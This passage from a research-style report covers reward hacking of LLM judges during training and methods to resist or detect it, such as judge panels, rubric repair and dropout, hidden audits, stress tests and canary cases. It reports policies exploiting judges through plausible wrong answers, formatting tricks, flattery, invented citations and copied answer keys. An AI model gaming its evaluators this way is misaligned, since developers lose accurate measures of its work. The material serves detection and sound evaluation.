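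Even a modest reduction in the variance of a panel's error helps against selection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that best-of-N overstates the winner's quality by at most √(2v log N) on average, where v is that variance. The bound assumes that each judge's average error is zero and that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, a panel of five has about half the error variance of one judge. The panel's bound for the best of 200 answers then equals a single judge's bound for the best of 16. Even an unlimited panel would reach that same bound at about 1,000 answers. A training run makes many more attempts than that, and it changes the distribution of errors as it goes.

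In an experiment with a very weak model and grade-school math problems, Afrin and Shihab used five scoring models to choose among 32 answers to each problem. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a single scorer did on average. A perfect judge would have reached 37%. Five other ways of using the scores, including taking the lowest one, did not beat the average by more than the margin of error.

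They also prove that agreement among judges can't rule out a shared mistake. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were better. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the panel.

Zhou's panel had a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge, and accepted an answer only when all three judges did. Before self-play, it accepted 44% of wrong answers. After one round of self-play against the Qwen judge alone, it accepted 55% in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. In the 55% run, the Llama judge alone accepted 57% of wrong answers, so also requiring the Qwen and Gemma judges to accept lowered the rate by only two percentage points.

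If the judges' errors had been independent, 47% would still have gotten through in that run, so the remaining correlation between the judges explains only 8 percentage points. The bigger problem was that answers written to score well with the Qwen judge also scored well with the other two.

Training against the panel didn't fix this. The panel accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 73% after, while accuracy stayed flat. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

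### What the panel proof assumes

Zhou offers a proof that no ordinary voting rule can solve the problem. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to one shared signal, how plausible a wrong answer looks, that each is more likely to accept as plausibility rises, and that their verdicts are independent given the plausibility. Under these assumptions, any rule in which an extra "accept" vote never hurts a candidate will also accept wrong answers more often as their plausibility rises. If every judge accepts the most plausible wrong answers, the panel will accept them too.

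Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, a unanimous panel would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but here it accepts 36.5%. Once a policy has learned to make all its wrong answers plausible, the panel accepts 73% of them.

The proof doesn't cover judges that respond to something other than plausibility. If the panel in the example gained a checker that runs the code or looks up the sources and catches 80% of wrong answers, however plausible they are, its rate of accepting wrong answers would fall from 73% to 15%. A unanimous panel can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member, so on math problems a single commit-first judge would lower the rate to about 1%, and the other judges would add very little. But every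 extra judge with a veto also rejects some correct answers.

The assumption about the most plausible answers may be too pessimistic for some judges. In Zhou's data, the Llama judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose less than the other judges'. If a judge's acceptance rate levels off well below 100%, the rate for any panel that includes it and requires a unanimous vote will level off too.

### Repairing the rubric

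For open-ended tasks, a developer can try to close gaps in the rubric before training. Yang and colleagues, who gave the example of the answer that puts Paris in Asia, do this with a loop of language-model agents called RubricArmor:

1. An attacker writes an answer with a deliberate flaw that should still get full marks.
2. The rubric judge grades it. If it gets full marks, another model checks that the flaw is real and serious.
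3. A repair agent rewrites the rubric.
4. The loop keeps the new rubric only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds per question. On nine sets of answer pairs with known winners, the repaired rubrics had an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an answer.

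These pairs contain fixed answers, and the evidence from training is less direct. Yang and colleagues trained three policies on rubrics from each method, and RubricArmor's policies came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. GPT-4.1, which had rated refusals above real stories in Liu's experiment, judged all of them. Some leads were tiny, such as a length-controlled win rate of 42.4% against 42.2%. Without a gold measure tracked through training, we can't tell from these results whether the repaired rubrics delayed exploitation or prevented it.

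### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each training step. With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, five count toward the reward at one step and a different five may count at the next. The same five apply to all answers to a question, so GRPO can still compare them.

Dropout makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, without changing which answers score higher on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion independently has an even chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suspect that this noise slows the learning of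 easy tricks aimed at one criterion, but they don't present this as an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge on separate benchmarks. The table gives the gold judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, peak | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
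| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, peak | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the gold score fell by 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and by 21.5 points with none dropped. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5, well above either late average with dropout. Finding that peak requires a gold judge, and Sonnet's price per token was at least 20 times the training judge's.

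The gains were less consistent in smaller models, and each setting had only one run. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria and using POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, both did slightly worse than dropping none.

Random dropping also works poorly when two criteria cover nearly the same thing. At a rate of 50%, it removes both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one remains to reward the trick. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block removes both half the time, and it improved the gold score at every model size. Neither version can penalize a flaw that no criterion covers.

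### Retraining the judge

A judge can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judge models on answers from older chatbots, using three training methods, then tested them on answers from newer, more capable chatbots. Every test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same chatbot. On math problems, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer answers in all nine cases.

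Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points and lowered it by at most 3.3 points on the older ones. The judges also did up to 10 points worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, so a judge needs training on new questions as well as new answers.

Nobody was optimizing against these judges. Under optimization, a judge can go out of date much faster, as Wang's frozen judge did. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers might counter that, but it requires correct labels. Singh and colleagues could take theirs from an answer key, but for essays and advice, people would have to supply them. The developer would need a new batch each time the policy changed enough to fool the judge again.

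## Detecting exploitation and reporting judged results

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and look for signs that a policy is exploiting it. Most of these checks compare the judge's scores with evidence that isn't used in the optimization.

### A hidden sample with known answers

The most direct way to detect exploitation is to test the policy on a few hundred questions with known answers. The developer keeps the known answers out of the judge's prompt and out of the reward. At regular intervals, a program checks the policy's answers against the known ones. If the judge's pass rate rises but accuracy doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the judge. Zhou calls this a hidden-anchor audit and used as few as 128 questions per round.

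The check can detect exploitation that looks like modest progress. With the strongest judge in Wang's math runs, acceptance of held-out answers rose by 11 points for the smaller policy and 12 for the larger one, but accuracy showed no net change.

A hidden sample also helps before training. Zhou scores a setup by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, the score was 0.65 × 0.79, or 0.51. A Llama 3.1 8B model that judged its own answers accepted only 13% of the wrong ones, so its score couldn't exceed 0.13, and self-play inflated its pass rate less. Zhou uses the score only to rank setups by risk.

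A final-answer check depends on a program that reads answers correctly, and training can change the policy's output so that the program misreads it. In one of Wang's pairings, the policy almost entirely stopped writing the marker before its final answer after step 50. A program that required the marker would have recorded a collapse in accuracy. Wang's program used the last number in the answer when the marker was missing, which caused a few misreadings but kept the measure usable. The check also can't detect bad reasoning that reaches the right result, and it can't grade an essay.

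Some developers may want to use the audit to correct the reward, not just monitor it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested this with a half-billion-parameter model that already produced many exploits, because they made up 30% of its fine-tuning examples. The verifier rewarded correct answers and exploits equally. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusting the updates increased correct answers and reduced exploits. A developer who uses an audit in training needs a second hidden sample to measure the result.

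### Checking exposure before training

An exposure audit estimates how often the policy will receive undeserved rewards because of each known flaw. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates, and tested every flaw on 471 problems. The audit identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 main runs with exploitation.

The audit can also help a developer choose a judge. Qwen3.6 35B accepted a bare symbol as the answer to 84.7% of the problems, while Qwen3.8 27B accepted no tested flaw on more than 1.5% of them. Even if the flaws that Qwen3.8 27B sometimes accepted had appeared at their highest measured frequency, it would have given fewer than 0.17 undeserved rewards per step. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

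But that level isn't a safe limit. In three later runs, flaws with starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46 replaced the first exploited flaw. The audit also covers only the 14 families on its list, so it would have missed the ordinary wrong answers in Wang's runs and the invented requirements in Liu's.

### The self-internalization gap

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a cheaper signal than grading every checkpoint with a panel of three leading models. The signal, called the self-internalization gap, comes from the policy's own probabilities:

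1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token of each answer, with the rubric still in the prompt.
3. Calculate it again for the same answer without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the answers.

$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

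If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. A typical token is about 1.35 times as likely when the policy is given the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. A policy that only learns to fool the judge is less likely to close the gap.

Over four training runs, two in medicine and two in science, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint every time, so it was never a reason to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with larger policies.

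The correlations make the signal look more precise than it is. Two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly even if they turn at different times. For early stopping, the timing of the peak matters more, and 100 steps is a wide margin in runs of fewer than 500.

The method also needs a rubric and access to token probabilities, and each setup had only one training run. The main problem it fails to detect is a bad rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, although the panel usually preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.

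### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, also built an agent that searches a training log for exploitation. The log contains the prompts, outputs, scores, step numbers and rubrics, but nothing about the planted bias. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, uses code to count how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

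The best version of the agent detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of when exploitation began differed from the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps. Of those, 82 came from the run with the slowly spreading layout, where the estimate still fell within the range of plausible onsets. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected exploitation in all six runs, with total errors of 198 to 420 steps depending on the model it used. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed exploitation in all three health runs, and showing them the scores didn't help.

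These results show that an agent can use a log to identify when exploitation began, but not that it can detect exploitation early enough to give a warning. In one run, the agent put the onset at step 86, five steps before the reference onset, but it had later outputs to compare with. All six runs contained exploitation, so we can't use them to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run had a single planted bias with a visible feature, such as self-praise. An arithmetic slip in an otherwise normal solution would probably be harder to find. Wang and colleagues haven't tested several biases at once.

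### Stress tests

A stress test changes an answer's layout and checks whether the judge's score falls. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, compare that fall with the one caused by rewording the answer while keeping its layout:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

Each Δ is the original score minus the average score of five altered versions. The test flags an answer if G exceeds about 0.6. For one clear and accurate summary, the Δ values were 0.08 and 0.15 and G was 0.35, so the test didn't flag it.

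The ratio's weakness is that its denominator can become very small or even negative, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the content and so should barely change a good judge's score either. In the paper's own example of exploitation, the falls were 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a G of 1.63, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1.

Akter and colleagues combined the test with two other detectors, one for invalid reasoning and one that tracks the correlation between judge and human scores. They report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 human-labeled cases. If 17% of the cases involve exploitation, as they report, the detectors would catch about 160 of 205 exploits and raise about 56 false alarms. But the paper gives the same precision and recall for GPT-4 judging summaries, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Its comparison of detectors gives 71.7% precision and 75.2%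 recall for the full system, which is probably a fairer summary.

The warnings came a median of three checkpoints (out of ten) before human raters began to prefer the policy's answers less than half the time. Penalizing format or switching judges in response raised the human win rate from 52.1% to 60.4%.

The stress test alone caught 12 to 18% of exploits that don't depend on layout, such as confident false statements, flattery and invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67 to 71% of these, but it needs human scores for recent outputs. A stress test is therefore most useful for exploits that depend on layout, such as the heavily formatted answers in Su's failed run.

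### Frozen test sets and canary cases

To detect memorization, Wahi splits each test suite once, before optimization, and never shows the optimizer the held-out cases or the details of its failures on them. Wahi releases only the overall pass rate on those cases. Most suites had four to eight held-out cases, so one case moved the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points, and Wahi treats such a result as a warning. If the same judge grades the held-out cases, the check also won't detect tricks that work on every case.

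A canary is a test case that no sound system can pass. Wahi got the idea from the impossible contract case that had exposed agents copying stored answers. Adding one canary to each suite takes little effort, and the canary can reveal a leaked answer key even if nobody knows how it leaked. It might also catch a trick that makes the judge accept any answer, though Wahi doesn't report such a case. It will miss an agent that copies only some answers or fails the canary on purpose.

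Over about fifty rounds of prompt rewriting, Wahi logged 13 interventions by these and other fixed rules. Six of them undid edits that an LLM reviewer had approved but that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 include the emptied rubric, which Wahi says only a human audit caught, so the count slightly overstates what the automatic rules did.

### Auditing a judged gain

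Suppose an agent's judged win rate against its original version climbs from 50% to 65% over ten rounds of prompt rewriting. With 500 test prompts, the rate's ordinary margin of error is ±4.2 points. Picking the best of ten equally good versions would add only about 3.4 points by luck, and less if their results correlate. The 15-point rise is too large to attribute to luck, so either the agent has improved or the judge has become more favorable to it.

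The developer fixes the final version, then draws 200 of the 500 comparisons at random. People choose the better answer in each without knowing which version wrote it or what the judge decided. The sample has to include the judge's losses as well as its wins, since labeling only the wins would hide good answers that the judge rejected. These are invented results:

| | Judge prefers final version | Judge prefers original | Total |
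|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer final version | 88 | 16 | 104 |
| People prefer original | 42 | 54 | 96 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

People preferred the final version in 104 of 200 comparisons, or 52%. The judge's sensitivity is 88/104, or 0.85, and its specificity is 54/96, or 0.56, so Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.41.

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.80 on outputs from before the optimization. The correction formula would turn the judged 65% into 75% with those old rates, compared with 52% with the new ones.

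The sample can also show directly whether the judge favors the final version. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends using a small labeled sample for every new policy to test whether a calibrated judge's average error is still zero. If it isn't, the evaluator should recalibrate or decline to report a level. A simple version of this test compares the 42 undeserved wins with the 16 undeserved losses. The difference is 26 out of 200, so the judge overstates the win rate by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 7.

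The next step is an interval for the corrected rate. A general form of the estimate is

$$\hat t = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat w_{\text{all}} - \hat w_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the human win rate in the sample, and the two $\hat w$ terms are the judged win rates on all 500 comparisons and on the 200 in the sample. Both judged rates are 65% here, so the estimate is 52% whatever the value of λ, but the interval depends on it.

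| Method | λ | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula with the new error rates | 2.4 | 52% ± 12 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 52% ± 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.45 | 52% ± 6.5 points |

Fiedler shows that the correction formula is equivalent to setting λ to 1/J. If the judged rate in the sample had been 4 points too high by chance, the formula would have moved the estimate by about 10 points. Lee and colleagues show when the corrected estimate has less variance than human labels alone, and in this example it has more. Prediction-powered inference instead sets λ to minimize the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds in simulations that efficient methods of this kind help most when J is small.

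The best interval runs from about 45% to 59%. It rules out a true win rate of 65% but is consistent with a small gain, no gain, or a slight loss.

### How many labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the gain the developer needs to detect. This table uses the earlier sample-size formula to estimate how many labels give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate from 50%. The last two columns assume unlimited judged comparisons and differ in the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

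| True win rate | Human labels alone | With the judge as accurate as before (ρ² = 0.36) | With the judge after exploitation (ρ² = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 87 | 56 | 71 |
| 60% | 196 | 125 | 160 |
| 55% | 784 | 502 | 640 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 3,140 | 4,000 |

About 90 human labels are therefore enough to distinguish a real 15-point gain from no gain, a number affordable for most published comparisons. Confirming a 2-point gain takes thousands of labels and more prompts than most benchmarks contain.

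In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that a judge starts to save a worthwhile number of labels when ρ² reaches about 0.4. At that point, each label provides as much information as roughly 1.5 labels would without the judge. The judge in this example was just below this threshold before the optimization and far below it afterward.

All of these calculations assume that people's choices are correct, but Wen's readers approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Raters therefore need enough time and expertise to check what they read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends keeping expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment and mental health, where the judgments involve values.

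A developer who keeps optimizing after a disappointing audit has to label new outputs from the next final version. Auditing ten versions and reporting the best would bring back the winner's curse in the human labels.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for reporting judged evaluations includes the quantity being estimated, whether the result is corrected, and where the calibration labels came from. It also includes the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals and a statement of which sources of randomness they cover. For comparisons between models, it adds the difference in J.

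An optimized system needs a few more items, because readers also have to know how much pressure the judge was under. For the example above, a report could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model and version, full prompt, both answer orders, ties counted as half |
| Optimization target | The same judge scored every draft during all ten rounds |
| Related models | Whether the judge, the agent and any model that filtered training data share a developer or model family |
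| Search | 80 prompt variants, including discarded ones, chosen on separate development prompts |
| Judged result | 65% ± 4.2 points on 500 test prompts |
| Gold check | 200 random comparisons from the final version, one blinded human label each |
| Judge's errors on those outputs | Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.56, J = 0.41 |
| Corrected result | 52% ± 6.5 points |

The entry on the target should cover every use of the judge during development, including choosing drafts and filtering training data. If a different judge did the final grading, the report should name both. Describing a judge only as "held-out" is not enough, because Liu's refusing policy scored well with a held-out judge from the same company as the gold judge.

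The headline claim should be based on the corrected result. Fiedler advises weakening a claim when the diagnostics look bad, rather than switching to whichever estimator gives the best number. Here the developer could report that the judge preferred the final version 65% of the time, but that human raters found no clear improvement.
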